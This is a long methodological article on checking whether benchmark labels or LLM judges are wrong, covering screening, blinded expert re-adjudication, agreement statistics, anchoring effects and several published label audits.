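The choice depends mainly on how many models' answers are available.

| Models available | Screen |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 15 | Count rejections among the strongest three to ten judges |
| About 15 to 30 | Use the same count, and add the pairs with the lowest item-total correlation |
| More than about 30, from weak to strong | Fit the curves, and add the pairs that every model failed |

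The boundaries come from Land and Bikel's thinned-out panels and are approximate. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organizations for their correlations.

Most of the cost is in collecting the answers. For 1,000 pairs shown in both orders, five judges have to make 10,000 judgments and 60 judges have to make 120,000. The statistics take little computing time, and Truong and colleagues needed about a minute for a benchmark of 1,000 questions. For an established benchmark, it is therefore worth looking for saved answers first. Land and Bikel released theirs, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* dataset has results for 180 models on 21,905 items. If nobody has saved any answers, a small budget is better spent on a count with about five strong judges.

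Reviewers should go as far down the list as they have time for. If they have time for 100 pairs, they should review the 100 most suspicious ones, even if the method's own cutoff flags more or fewer. On a small set like JudgeBench, where the best judges fail about 20 pairs each, reviewers can skip the ranking and review every pair that at least one of those judges failed.

In a specialist field, reviewers should expect more false alarms and check each flagged pair against authoritative sources before taking up an expert's time. In the cybersecurity audit, this step cleared about two-thirds of the flagged questions. For pairs that depend on taste, no screen based on models' answers is reliable, because strong models may share a preference that many people don't have.

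## Having experts judge the suspect pairs again

After a screen flags suspect pairs, people have to decide which of the labels are wrong, a step called re-adjudication. Reviewers have their own errors and preferences, so a good protocol tests the reviewers as well as the labels.

### The protocol

1. Choose the pairs. If the aim is to compare two judges, it is enough to review the pairs on which they gave different verdicts, because the rest add equally to both scores whatever the right label is. If the aim is to repair the test set, the pairs that every strong judge fails matter most. When there are too many, reviewers should take a random sample. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, re-examined labels for whether news summaries contained unsupported claims. In one set they reviewed the first 100 of 242 disputed summaries and assumed the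 other 142 would turn out the same way, which is risky if the order isn't random.

2. Add a control sample. Controls are pairs not under suspicion, drawn at random from the same subjects. They can reveal wrong labels that the screen missed, and they show how often reviewers reject sound labels. In the audit by Li and colleagues, the reviewers reversed none of the labels on 20 controls and were indecisive on two. With so few pairs, the true reversal rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). A hundred controls without a reversal would lower that limit to 3%.

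3. Hide the label and the judges' verdicts. Reviewers also shouldn't see which models wrote the answers, the item's original number (which would let them look up the label) or the reason for its selection. In a study of medical answers, Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, told reviewers that others had noticed issues with the excerpt, which invites them to look for faults.

4. Shuffle the answers. One random order for everyone is simple and stops the labeled answer from always coming first. A separate order for each reviewer is better, because two reviewers who both lean towards the first answer will then disagree instead of appearing to confirm each other.

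5. Fix the criterion and the permitted references. The benchmark's own criterion tests whether its labels are right, while the judges' grading prompt tests whether the judges followed their instructions. A third criterion tests neither. When Cecil and Freedman had medical experts review 65 passages that a judge had flagged in another dataset, MedExpert, the experts found errors in 51. But they used a broader idea of error than MedExpert's annotators, so these are not necessarily 51 wrong labels. As for references, Li and colleagues allowed reference works, calculators and code, and banned AI assistants and the benchmarks' label files. The ban on assistants is sensible because reviewers who consult a model may simply repeat a judge's verdict.

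6. Collect independent decisions. Suppose 30 of 100 suspect labels are wrong, and a reviewer picks the defensible answer 90% of the time. Working alone, the reviewer rejects 27 of the wrong labels and seven of the 70 sound ones. If two such reviewers make their mistakes independently and a label falls only when both reject it, they reject about 24 wrong labels and fewer than one sound label. For problems with a definite answer, reviewers should write down their own solution before they read the two answers.

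7. Settle disagreements. The two reviewers can discuss the pair, or a third can decide it. Discussion quickly corrects slips, but the more confident person may prevail. A third reviewer costs more and should see both sets of reasons without names. In either case, the original decisions should stay on file.

8. Record reasons. Each reviewer notes the fact, calculation or clause of the criterion that decided the pair. Without this note, nobody can later distinguish a correction from a difference in taste.

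Some ways of settling disagreements let the models' predictions determine the label. When Atasoy and colleagues' two reviewers could not agree, the final label was the majority of five votes: the original label, two models' predictions and the two reviewers' decisions. The reviewers' votes cancelled out, so they did not affect the result. If both models rejected the original label, it lost 3–2, and if only one did, it won 3–2.

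Li and colleagues used a model as the second reviewer, although their plan called for a person. The model and the first reviewer disagreed on 39 of 183 items, and an author of the study settled those. A person made every final decision, but no second person checked for any mistakes that the model and the first reviewer shared.

### Both, neither and cannot determine

A judging example from Zheng and colleagues shows why reviewers need more than two choices. A customer buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45, which comes to $280. One answer gives $115 and the other $295. A reviewer who has to pick one might choose $295 because it is closer, but if the criterion is correctness, neither answer is acceptable.

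The "both acceptable" option keeps an ambiguous pair from looking mislabeled, which can happen when a reviewer has to choose and prefers the answer labeled worse. In one part of LLMBar, the worse answer follows a version of the instruction that a model rewrote. Land and Bikel found that this can accidentally leave two reasonable answers.

"Cannot determine" is for reviewers who lack the knowledge, time or evidence to decide. Pairs marked this way should go to a different reviewer, whereas "both acceptable" and "neither acceptable" are findings about the pair. In MT-Bench's original vote collection, people could skip up to five questions if they weren't confident, and they had instructions to use the tie button sparingly. That instruction discourages lazy ties but also turns some real ties into preferences.

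A forced choice mixes up several causes of disagreement. Suppose 100 reviewers choose between two answers, and 60 choose the first.

- All 100 may find both answers acceptable and pick one for trivial reasons.
- Sixty may accept only the first answer and 40 only the second, because they read the criterion differently.
- Only the first answer may be acceptable, and 40 reviewers may have made a mistake.

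Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, express this as

o = F · E · θ.

Here θ lists how many reviewers would, after careful thought, accept only the first answer, only the second, or both. The matrix E describes their mistakes, and F describes how someone who accepts both picks one. A forced choice reveals only the final split, o, which many combinations of F, E and θ can produce. Letting reviewers mark every acceptable answer removes F but not E, so the written reasons are still needed to tell mistakes from different readings.

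The effect can change which judge looks best. Guerdan and colleagues compared five commercial models as judges of whether online comments were toxic. The usual validation method selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for several reasonable ratings. These were ratings of single texts, so the size of the effect may differ for pairs.

### Cohen's kappa

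Mao used Cohen's kappa for the astronomy questions, which corrects the reviewers' agreement for chance. Multiplying the two reviewers' shares for each option and adding up the products gives the agreement expected by chance. In a simplified example, two reviewers judge 100 pairs, and "both", "neither" and "cannot determine" count together as indecisive.

| | Second reviewer: answer 1 | Second reviewer: answer 2 | Second reviewer: indecisive | Total |
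|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: answer 1 | 38 | 4 | 3 | 45 |
| First reviewer: answer 2 | 4 | 34 | 2 | 40 |
| First reviewer: indecisive | 3 | 2 | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 45 | 40 | 15 | 100 |

They agree on 38 + 34 + 10 = 82 pairs, a share of 0.82. Chance agreement is 0.45² + 0.40² + 0.15² = 0.385, which gives κ = (0.82 − 0.385) / (1 − 0.385) ≈ 0.71.

Almost the same raw agreement can produce a kappa near zero if reviewers choose one answer much more often than the other. In Cecil and Freedman's study, two medical experts reviewed each of 114 passages. Both found an error in 90, both found none in two, and they disagreed on 22, so they agreed 81% of the time. But the experts found an error about 89% of the time, so they would agree on about 80% of passages by chance. Kappa is therefore about 0.04. Cecil and Freedman report 0.05 for Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure that also works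 when the number of reviewers varies.

With pairs, kappa also depends on how the decisions are counted. Suppose two reviewers both reject the label on 90 of 114 shuffled pairs, both accept it on two and split on 22. If each decision is counted as accepting or rejecting the label, their kappa is again 0.04. If it is counted as choosing answer 1 or answer 2, chance agreement is about 50% because of the shuffling, and kappa is about 0.61. The reviewers agree well on which answer is better, but the set contains too few sound labels to show whether they can recognize one. Adding control pairs whose labels are probably sound helps with this. A report on a review should therefore give the raw agreement, the kappa and the full table of decisions.

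### Anchoring and the MT-Bench votes

Anchoring is the pull of an opinion that someone sees before making a decision. In 2023, while collecting votes for MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4's written judgment to voters who had disagreed with it. The voters could call the judgment wrong, or call it reasonable and either keep or change their choice. They found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. This well-known result is often read as evidence that AI judges can correct people.

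If the 34% is part of the 75%, as the three buttons imply, voters called GPT-4's judgment reasonable but kept their own choice in 41% of cases, and rejected GPT-4's judgment in the remaining 25%. The 41% may be the most useful number for someone checking labels, because many of those voters apparently thought a sensible person could prefer either answer. This suggests that those pairs were ambiguous, although some voters may just have been polite.

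Zheng and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's judgments may help people judge better. The 34% figure is consistent with that, but it doesn't show whether GPT-4 corrected voters' mistakes or just persuaded them. Voters who disagreed with GPT-4 saw an argument for its choice, but those who agreed never saw an argument for the other answer. Some voters might also have changed their minds if asked to look again without any argument.

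GPT-4 could also write plausible reasons for a bad verdict. In the bookstore example, it correctly listed the costs as $100, $90 and $90, but added them up to $295 and declared that answer correct. When asked to solve the problem separately, it got the correct total, $280. When GPT-4 compared two answers about business etiquette in Japan, it praised whichever came first as more detailed.

A better experiment would use pairs with known verdicts, showing some reviewers a sound argument and others an equally polished unsound one. If 34% switched after a sound argument and 30% after an unsound one, persuasion would explain most of the switching.

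Atasoy and colleagues' review has a similar problem, because the reviewers saw the original label and both models' explanations before making their first decisions. When both models quoted an unsupported claim that the label had missed, the reviewers sided with them in 43 of 44 cases, compared with 27 of 40 when both models found nothing wrong with a summary labeled as faulty (counts calculated from the published percentages). A quoted claim is easy to check against the article, so the higher agreement may reflect good evidence. But seeing the claim quoted may just as easily have swayed the reviewers, and the study has no blinded group to test this.

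Showing experts an AI judge's reasoning is still worth the risk when an error is hard to find but easy to confirm. One passage in the medical study listed both Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis as causes of greasy stools. An expert first found no error, but agreed there was one after reading a comment from GPT-5, the study's AI judge, that ulcerative colitis typically doesn't cause them. The expert explained that the disease usually affects a part of the gut beyond where fat is absorbed. That reason wasn't in GPT-5's comment, so it is better evidence of a correction than a changed vote alone.

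The safest way to get this benefit is to add a second round. Reviewers first submit a blinded decision, then read the best argument for each answer without learning who wrote it. They can change their decision only if they cite something they checked themselves, such as a line of code or a passage in a reference work. Control pairs should go through the same round, and the results should include both the original and final decisions.

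### Who counts as an expert

Studies use the word "expert" for people with very different backgrounds. The MT-Bench study counted its graduate-student voters as experts, and Atasoy and colleagues' reviewers were two computer scientists. The medical study is more informative because it sent the same disputed passages to two kinds of reviewer.

Cecil and Freedman collected 541 chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and infectious diseases in children. Medical professionals, students training for medical jobs and AI researchers checked the answers passage by passage, and GPT-5 checked them separately. This produced 834 passages for further review. The first annotators disagreed with one another on 402, only GPT-5 found an error in 389, and 35 came from answers with a planted error that everyone had missed. In the remaining eight, the annotators found an error that GPT-5 did not.

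Medical experts judged these passages from their own knowledge. Fact-checkers searched for trusted published sources, such as hospital and government websites, and copied out the relevant sentences. Both groups saw the earlier comments at some point.

| | Medical experts | Fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 21 | 156 |
| Approximate pay | $130 an hour | $30 an hour |
| Passages with an error | 692 | 596 |
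| Passages without an error | 120 | 172 |
| Passages on which reviewers split | 22 | 66 |
| Agreement where two people reviewed a passage | 81% | 67% |
| First judgments of "needs research" | 12% | 35% |

The two groups agreed on 73% of passages. On 18%, only the experts found an error, and on 9%, only the fact-checkers did. The experts' count is higher partly because of the procedure. Experts who had found no error, or who needed more research, read the comments and answered again, with instructions to assume the comments were correct. Experts who had already found an error weren't asked again, so the comments could only increase the number of errors found. The share of judgments in which experts found an error rose from 65% to 85%, so nearly a quarter of the final error findings appeared only after the comments.

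The groups also treated missing evidence differently. One chatbot answer said that Rocky Mountain spotted fever, a tick-borne infection, can cause long-term fatigue and dizziness. A fact-checker searched the websites of major hospitals, found no mention of these effects and counted the claim as a fabrication. A medical expert considered them possible complications for some people. Patient information pages don't list every complication, so a missing one is weak evidence of an error.

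Even when the groups agreed, their reasons sometimes conflicted. Another answer said that people with cystic fibrosis typically need 200–300% of the standard calories. The fact-checker cited a children's hospital that says many teenagers with the disease need 30–50% more than others. The expert wrote that many children need two to three times the usual intake. Both marked the passage as seriously wrong because it also contained other errors, such as presenting a diabetes product as specific to cystic fibrosis. The verdicts alone would not show that they disagreed about calories.

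A medical qualification did not guarantee careful checking. In the first round, medical professionals found 12% of the errors in the reference labels based on expert review, students found 22% and AI researchers found 37%. The groups saw different passages, so this isn't a fair ranking. Much of the difference may be because the students and AI researchers had to consult at least one source for each answer, while the medical professionals did not.

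The choice of reviewers also affects a judge's score. GPT-5 found 80% of the errors in the labels based on fact-checking and 71% of those in the labels based on expert review. Its own findings had helped select the passages, so both figures are probably too high for a new judge.

An expert on a test pair is someone who can solve the problem without seeing the answers and knows which evidence would settle it. Published sources are better for checking a dosage, a quotation or a date, while specialists are better at deciding whether a general rule applies to a particular patient. When a pair needs both, the specialist should see the evidence from the source check and explain any disagreement with it.

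### Turning decisions into classifications

After the blinded decisions are complete, someone who didn't take part in the review can match them with the gold labels and apply the rules below.

| Decisions by two reviewers | Classification | Check before accepting it |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose the labeled answer | Sound label, and a hard pair if judges often miss it | The reasons identify what is wrong with the other answer |
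| Both choose the other answer | Mislabeled | The reasons follow from the benchmark's own criterion |
| Both say "both acceptable" | Ambiguous | The criterion has no tie-breaker that the reviewers overlooked |
| Both say "neither acceptable" | Ambiguous | The criterion doesn't rank wrong answers |
| They make different decisions | Unresolved | A third reviewer identifies the cause |
| Either says "cannot determine" | Unresolved | A better-qualified reviewer tries the pair |

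When reviewers disagree about a pair, the reason they disagree helps show whether it is hard or ambiguous. If one reviewer says the average speed is 45 miles an hour and another works out that it is 40, the first has made a mistake and the pair is hard. A pair is ambiguous if two reviewers understand all the facts and still apply the criterion differently. Unresolved pairs should stay marked as unresolved, because forcing them into another category would repeat the original labeling problem.

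### Signs of a failed review

Low agreement suggests that the reviewers can't serve as a standard for the judge. In *Beyond Social Pressure*, Au and Noronha (2026) had people and GPT-4o decide whether a chatbot had abandoned its position under philosophical pressure. Two people reviewed 30 of the same items, and their kappa was 0.395 with each other and 0.405 to 0.469 with GPT-4o. Au and Noronha attribute the low agreement mainly to borderline cases. That is plausible, but with 30 items the kappa between the two people could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.7. A result like this calls for testing the criterion again on more items.

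Agreement can also vary between benchmarks within a single review. In Li and colleagues' audit, the first reviewer and the model agreed on 83.5% of the JudgeBench items, with a kappa of 0.74, but on only 58.0% of the RewardBench items, with a kappa of 0.29. The RewardBench decisions therefore deserve less confidence.

Overturned control labels are another warning that the review may be unreliable. Reviewers who are 90% accurate will reject some correct labels, as a judge with that accuracy would. If 3% of the control labels are wrong, these reviewers will overturn about 12 in 100. A high rejection rate can also mean that the benchmark has more wrong labels than expected, so a stronger reviewer should examine the overturned controls before anyone discards the review.

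The most serious failure is a reviewer who can't solve the problems. The signs are frequent "cannot determine" decisions, reasons that mention only tone or layout, and wrong solutions to a few test problems with verified answers. When such a reviewer rejects a label, the rejection is no better evidence than a weak judge's. If no qualified person is available, running the code or checking the proof by computer is more useful than another opinion.

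## What audits found behind reported judge failures

Few published audits meet all of these standards, but four of them closely examined cases where models contradicted the recorded answer. Whether the labels or the judges were usually at fault varied by test set.

### A blinded audit of two judges

In September 2026, Li and colleagues audited the apparent failures of GPT-6 Astra and the probability-only judge JEV. The audit covered 990 items: 400 pairs from RewardBench, all 350 pairs from JudgeBench and 240 single answers from HaluEval. Three groups of items went to review:

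- 108 items on which exactly one judge matched the gold label
- 55 items on which neither judge matched it
- 20 controls on which both judges did

One member of the research team reviewed all 183 items blind. The second reviewer was the model Claude Fable 5.1, and an author settled disagreements between the two. That author had seen the overall results up to then, but not the label or verdicts for any single item. Of the 183 final decisions, 36 were indecisive.

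### JudgeBench: real mistakes in one judge, contestable pairs in the other

GPT-6 contradicted the gold label on 24 JudgeBench pairs and JEV on 75, including 15 pairs where both did. Li and colleagues report the decisions for each group of pairs but don't break them down by judge, so the last two rows of this table are calculated from their counts.

| Pairs | Apparent failures | Judge wrong | Label wrong | Indecisive |
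|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed by GPT-6 alone | 9 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Failed by JEV alone | 60 | 56 | 0 | 4 |
| Failed by both | 15 | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| All of GPT-6's failures | 24 | 5 | 2 | 17 |
| All of JEV's failures | 75 | 60 | 1 | 14 |

The review confirmed 80% of JEV's apparent failures but only 21% of GPT-6's. Someone who read only JEV's failures would conclude that JudgeBench is a good test with a few doubtful pairs, but most of the pairs that GPT-6 appeared to fail were doubtful.

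The two judges had similar numbers of contestable pairs, 14 and 17, but the first made 60 real mistakes and the second made five. The formula for label errors among failures predicts this effect, except that here it comes mainly from ambiguous pairs. The reviewers found only two label errors among GPT-6's 24 failures, which fits a label error rate nearer 1% than 3%.

"Indecisive" covers several outcomes. Of the ten indecisive pairs that both judges failed, the reviewers found both answers acceptable in six and neither acceptable in two, and could not decide on the other two. So at most two of the ten are likely to be sound pairs that were too hard for the reviewers. The 11 indecisive pairs that only one judge failed have no such breakdown.

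The subject of the question made a difference too. Here are the 69 pairs that only one judge failed:

| Subject | For GPT-6 | For JEV | Indecisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 14 | 1 | 7 |
| Reasoning | 27 | 0 | 2 |
| Math | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Coding | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Nearly a third of the knowledge pairs were indecisive, compared with 9% of the others. One would expect more contestable pairs among the knowledge questions because MMLU-Pro added answer options to them. But these questions also come from many fields, and a specialist might have settled some that a general reviewer could not.

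Bad labels did not cause the gap between the judges. GPT-6 was 14.6 points more accurate than JEV when scored against the gold labels, and 16.0 points more accurate when scored against the reviewers' decisions. A preference for longer answers did not cause JEV's loss either. On pairs whose answers differed in length by no more than about 15%, JEV scored 75.1% and GPT-6 scored 94.1%.

The reviewers were indecisive on two controls, both of them among the seven from JudgeBench. With so few controls, the true share of ambiguous pairs among those that both judges pass could be anywhere from 4% to 71%. Some of the judges' recorded successes are therefore probably open to dispute as well.

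### Where hard pairs turn up

If the strongest judge's failures are mostly contestable, anyone who wants hard pairs has to look elsewhere. Li and colleagues sorted 4,850 items from RewardBench, JudgeBench and HaluEval by how many of 13 other judges contradicted the label, then compared JEV with GPT-6 in each group. They scored both against the original labels.

| Other judges that contradicted the label | Items | JEV | GPT-6 |
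|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,286 | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| 1–2 | 639 | 95.5% | 95.8% |
| 3–5 | 359 | 71.9% | 85.0% |
| 6–9 | 255 | 40.8% | 56.1% |
| 10–13 | 311 | 9.6% | 9.6% |

GPT-6's entire lead comes from items that some judges get right and others don't. On JudgeBench alone, it led by 29 points on items that three to five other judges failed and by 42 points on items that six to nine failed.

In the last group, both judges score 9.6%. Guessing would give about 50%, so something must lead nearly all judges to the same answer. The cause could be a trap or a wrong label. Most of these 311 items have had no human review, but the audited part of HaluEval suggests that wrong labels are common among them.

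### HaluEval: wrong labels behind nearly every shared failure

Both judges contradicted the label on 26 of the 240 HaluEval answers. The reviewers agreed with the judges on 24 of them, confirmed the label on one and were undecided on one. Of the 24 answers, 23 were labeled hallucinated although the supplied evidence supported them, and one was labeled not hallucinated although the evidence did not support it.

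HaluEval's hallucinated answers are supposed to contain a planted error, but Li and colleagues note that some of them mean the same as the correct answer.

The 240 answers belong to 120 questions, so 120 of the answers are labeled as hallucinated. At least 23 of those labels, or 19%, were wrong. In the full set of 3,000 answers, JEV and GPT-6 each detected about 80% of the answers labeled as hallucinated. If the audited questions are typical, most of the 20% they missed were mislabeled and contained no hallucination.

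Correcting the labels also changed which judge scored higher. With the original labels, JEV scored 87.5% and GPT-6 scored 86.7%. With 28 labels replaced, JEV scored 95.8% and GPT-6 scored 98.3%. The ranking also reversed on the Brier score, which measures how far the judges' stated probabilities are from the recorded answers (lower is better). The correction lowered JEV's Brier score from 0.176 to 0.062 and GPT-6's from 0.245 to 0.032.

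### RewardBench: a mixture

On RewardBench, the 14 pairs that both judges failed split almost evenly between sound, wrong and contestable labels. On another 29 pairs, only one of the two judges failed. The reviewers sided with GPT-6 on 17 of these and with JEV on five, and were undecided on seven. The next table gives totals for each judge on HaluEval and RewardBench, again calculated from the published decisions and each judge's accuracy before and after correction. For RewardBench, those figures are consistent with a range of totals.

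| Test set and judge | Apparent failures | Judge wrong | Label wrong | Indecisive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, GPT-6 | 32 | 3 | 28 | 1 |
| HaluEval, JEV | 30 | 5 | 24 | 1 |
| RewardBench, GPT-6 | 26 | 4–9 | 7–12 | 10 |
| RewardBench, JEV | 31 | 14–19 | 5–10 | 7 |

On RewardBench, as on JudgeBench, the weaker judge has the larger share of real failures. But the RewardBench figures are less reliable, because the person and the model agreed much less often on those pairs.

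On four HaluEval answers, JEV matched a wrong label and GPT-6 contradicted it, so the original score also gave JEV credit for four wrong verdicts. The audit found these mistakes only because it reviewed GPT-6's reported failures as well as JEV's.

### Verifying the Verifiers

Like HaluEval, other tests of factual accuracy contain supported statements that are labeled as unsupported. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) studied models that decide whether a document supports a statement. They combined examples from 14 datasets and looked for bad labels in four steps.

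1. A model read each statement without its document and removed those that nobody could verify, such as "This is not considered overpopulation", where "this" could be anything. About 42% of the examples went at this point. Another 3% went because they copied the document almost word for word. After some balancing, 1,749 examples remained.
2. Four models (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B) judged every example and explained their verdicts. At least one of them contradicted the label on 40% of the examples.
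3. Three AI judges checked the explanations for those examples. One asked whether the explanation covered every important part of the statement, another whether the verdict followed from the reasoning, and another whether each step was justified. An example stayed on the list only if all three approved, which left 344.
4. Two of the paper's authors, from a group of five, read the model's reasoning for each example. They recorded whether it was correct and whether anything about the example was debatable.

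If both reviewers found the reasoning correct and nothing debatable, the example counted as mislabeled. If both found the reasoning wrong and nothing debatable, it counted as a model error. Everything else counted as ambiguous.

| Finding | Examples | Share of the 344 reviewed | Share of all 1,749 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabeled | 117 | 34% | 6.7% |
| Ambiguous | 159 | 46% | 9.1% |
| Model error | 68 | 20% | 3.9% |

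Models were probably to blame for more than a fifth of their apparent failures, which was the share among the 344 examples whose labels were reviewed. About 700 examples drew at least one contradicting verdict, but roughly half were dropped without a label review because an AI judge found fault with the explanation. If the models were wrong on all of the dropped examples, the labels were wrong in about 17% of the 700 cases and ambiguous in 23%. The true shares probably lie between these figures and those for the 344.

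The reviewers agreed on only 52.4% of the examples at first. They rechecked 171 examples to separate reviewer mistakes from real ambiguity, but the final "ambiguous" group may still include examples that one reviewer got wrong.

Seo and colleagues sorted the ambiguous examples by main cause. In 38%, the document left out information or only hinted at it, as when it gave part of a name and the statement gave the full name. In 30%, the wording had several readings. Another 20% depended on outside knowledge, such as knowing that "Red Devils" and "United" both mean the football club Manchester United. Another 10% depended on numerical precision, such as whether "1,000" is a fair report of 1,000.3.

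The changes in label counts imply that at least 69 of the 117 corrections changed "not supported" to "supported". HaluEval's errors were also mostly supported statements labeled as unsupported. In both cases, people or programs apparently called a statement unsupported when it was a paraphrase or needed an easy inference.

### How the corrections changed scores

Seo and colleagues scored the models by macro F1, which calculates a score for each label from missed cases and false alarms, then averages the two labels' scores. Guessing on a balanced set gives about 50. The table gives scores on the original set, on the corrected set without the ambiguous examples, and on the ambiguous examples alone. Ranks among the nine models compared are in brackets.

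| Model | Original set | Corrected set | Ambiguous examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1) | 86.0 (1) | 26.7 (2) |
| MiniCheck | 73.4 (2) | 81.2 (5) | 30.9 (1) |
| o1 | 72.7 (3) | 85.4 (2) | 9.4 (6) |
| Qwen2.5 32B with R1 training | 70.8 (4) | 82.9 (3) | 8.7 (7) |
| Llama 3.3 70B with R1 training | 69.7 (5) | 81.7 (4) | 11.1 (4) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 (9) | 67.2 (9) | 13.5 (3) |

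All nine models gained between 8 and 13 points. MiniCheck, a small model trained for this task, fell from second to fifth because three larger models gained more. The original ranking put MiniCheck ahead of o1, but o1 scored 4 points higher than MiniCheck on the corrected set.

On the ambiguous examples, o1 scored 9.4, far below the 50 expected from guessing. Seo and colleagues suggest that scores are low because the source datasets treat borderline cases differently, but inconsistent labels should only bring scores down towards 50.

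The way the examples were selected must explain much of this result. An example could enter the ambiguous group only if a capable model had contradicted its label and defended the verdict well. With two possible labels, another model that agrees with that verdict also contradicts the label. If it agrees on 90 of 100 such examples, it matches only ten labels. Models that resemble the four screening models will therefore score close to zero, while a small model or one with different training will do better by disagreeing with them. The table shows this pattern, with Llama 3.1 8B beating o1 and MiniCheck coming first.

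Disagreement between models is a better sign of ambiguity because it doesn't depend on the labels. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1 gave the same verdict on 85.3% of the corrected set and 69.2% of the ambiguous examples. This comparison still has a selection effect, because reviewers were more likely to see examples on which models disagreed.

The way labels were selected for review may also have raised scores on the corrected set, because labels could change only where the output of one of the four models disagreed with them. The comparison excludes those four, but o1 comes from the same company as two of them and may make the same mistakes. The human reviewers limited this problem by rejecting the models' reasoning in 68 cases.

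### Error rates from random samples

Neither of these audits measures how common label errors are in a whole dataset, because both reviewed suspicious items in sets that had already been selected or filtered. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) came closer in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* by starting with random samples of 160 examples from each of four datasets in TRUE, a collection of tests in which a model decides whether a text is consistent with its source.

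GPT-4, PaLM 2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B judged every example with four different prompts, and averaging their probabilities gave a single verdict. Where that verdict contradicted the label, two of the paper's authors judged the example independently. They saw the examples in shuffled order, without the labels or the models' verdicts, and then discussed their disagreements.

| Dataset | Task | Models contradicted the label | Label wrong | Share of contradictions that were label errors |
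|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | Summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| BEGIN | Dialogue | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
| VitaminC | Checking claims against evidence | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| PAWS | Paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

The last column is calculated from the two before it. Overall, the reviewers found the label wrong in 46% of the contradictions, so the models were wrong more often than the labels. The paper's title is still fair, because nearly half of the models' apparent failures were due to wrong labels.

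In one clear labeling error, the source says Hillary Clinton was the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, and the text to be judged is "She is the nominee in 2016." The dataset labels this inconsistent, but the models gave a 98% probability that it was consistent, and the reviewers also judged it consistent. When the models contradicted a label with more than 95% confidence, the label was wrong more than two-thirds of the time.

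For the full datasets, the lower bounds of the 95% confidence intervals range from 3.0% for PAWS to 15.8% for BEGIN. The real rates could be higher than those in the table, because the reviewers accepted any label that the models agreed with and so would have missed mistakes shared by the models and the original labelers.

Nahum and colleagues ranked nine models by area under the curve, which is the chance that a model scores a consistent text above an inconsistent one. Correcting the labels again changed the ranking.

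| Model | Original labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa with earlier training on logical inference | 0.93 (1) | 0.91 (2) |
| DeBERTa | 0.84 (2) | 0.80 (8) |
| GPT-4 | 0.81 (3) | 0.93 (1) |
| GPT-4o | 0.81 (4) | 0.91 (4) |
| PaLM 2 | 0.81 (6) | 0.91 (3) |

Only the two versions of DeBERTa, a much smaller model, scored lower after the labels were corrected. Both had been trained on other examples from the same four datasets, so they had probably learned the labelers' patterns, including errors that the original labels counted as correct. The correction favored GPT-4 and PaLM 2, because labels changed only where the panel that included them had disagreed with the original label. But GPT-4o was not on the panel, and its score rose about as much.

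In the same study, agreement varied widely depending on who did the reviewing. Three workers from an online marketplace judged each of 400 examples, and their agreement was barely above chance, with a kappa of 0.07. The two authors reached 0.49 before discussion and 0.85 afterwards. Nahum and colleagues deliberately used workers with minimal qualifications, so trained workers might do much better.

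### Pairs that every model missed

Pairs that no model gets right should be the most suspect. Land and Bikel reviewed the 27 items that all 108 general-purpose models in their study missed. They judged 22 to be mislabeled and the other five to be matters of taste (counts from their item-by-item notes).

Hard pairs were unlikely to be in this group, so the finding is less conclusive than it sounds. Weak models tend to guess when they can't solve a pair, so a few of the 108 would match a correct label by luck. An answer that every model rejects usually has a flaw or a feature that is easy to see.

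That feature was often length. Fourteen of the 22 mislabeled items are part of the RM-Bench dispute over short answers, so whether their labels are wrong depends on how one ranks accuracy and usefulness. Without those 14, eight mislabeled items and five matters of taste remain.

Some of the eight are plain errors. One prompt asks why white clouds should not be allowed near schools. The answer labeled better makes general remarks about school safety in China, and the other points out that the question makes no sense. Four more come from a single problem, to write

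1 + 2 / (3 + 4/5)

as a fraction. All four answers labeled better begin by copying it as 1 + 2/3 + 4/5, then carry on as if they had copied it correctly and reach the right result, 29/19. Land and Bikel count these as mislabeled because the competing answer copies the expression correctly. A rule that looked only at the final number would not penalize the slip.

In three of the pairs that were matters of taste, both answers solve a math problem correctly, but the one labeled better is in plain text and the other uses formatted equations. One of these problems asks for an angle of a parallelogram, and both answers give 120 degrees. None of the 108 models picked the plain-text answer. The label has no basis in correctness, and the models appear to share a preference for neat notation.

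The 27 items also come from only 21 prompts, because RM-Bench turns each prompt into several pairs, so they are not all independent. Of the 27, 24 are from RM-Bench and none is from JudgeBench.

### How the audits compare

| Audit | What the models judged | How items reached review | Reviewers | Blinding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Pairs, and single answers in HaluEval | Either of two judges contradicted the label, plus 20 controls | One team member, with an author settling differences from a model | Labels and verdicts hidden |
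| Seo and colleagues | Single statements | One of four models contradicted the label and gave reasoning that three AI judges approved | Two of five authors for each item | Reviewers read the model's reasoning |
| Nahum and colleagues | Single texts | A panel of models contradicted the label in a random sample | Two authors | Labels and verdicts hidden |
| Land and Bikel, 27 items | Pairs and two items with four answers | All 108 general-purpose models contradicted the label | The two authors | None described |

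The two audits without blinding upheld the fewest labels overall, 20% in Seo and colleagues' audit and none in Land and Bikel's. Reviewers who have just read a good argument against a label, or who know that every model rejects it, may agree too readily. But these two audits also selected the most suspicious items, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the lack of blinding.

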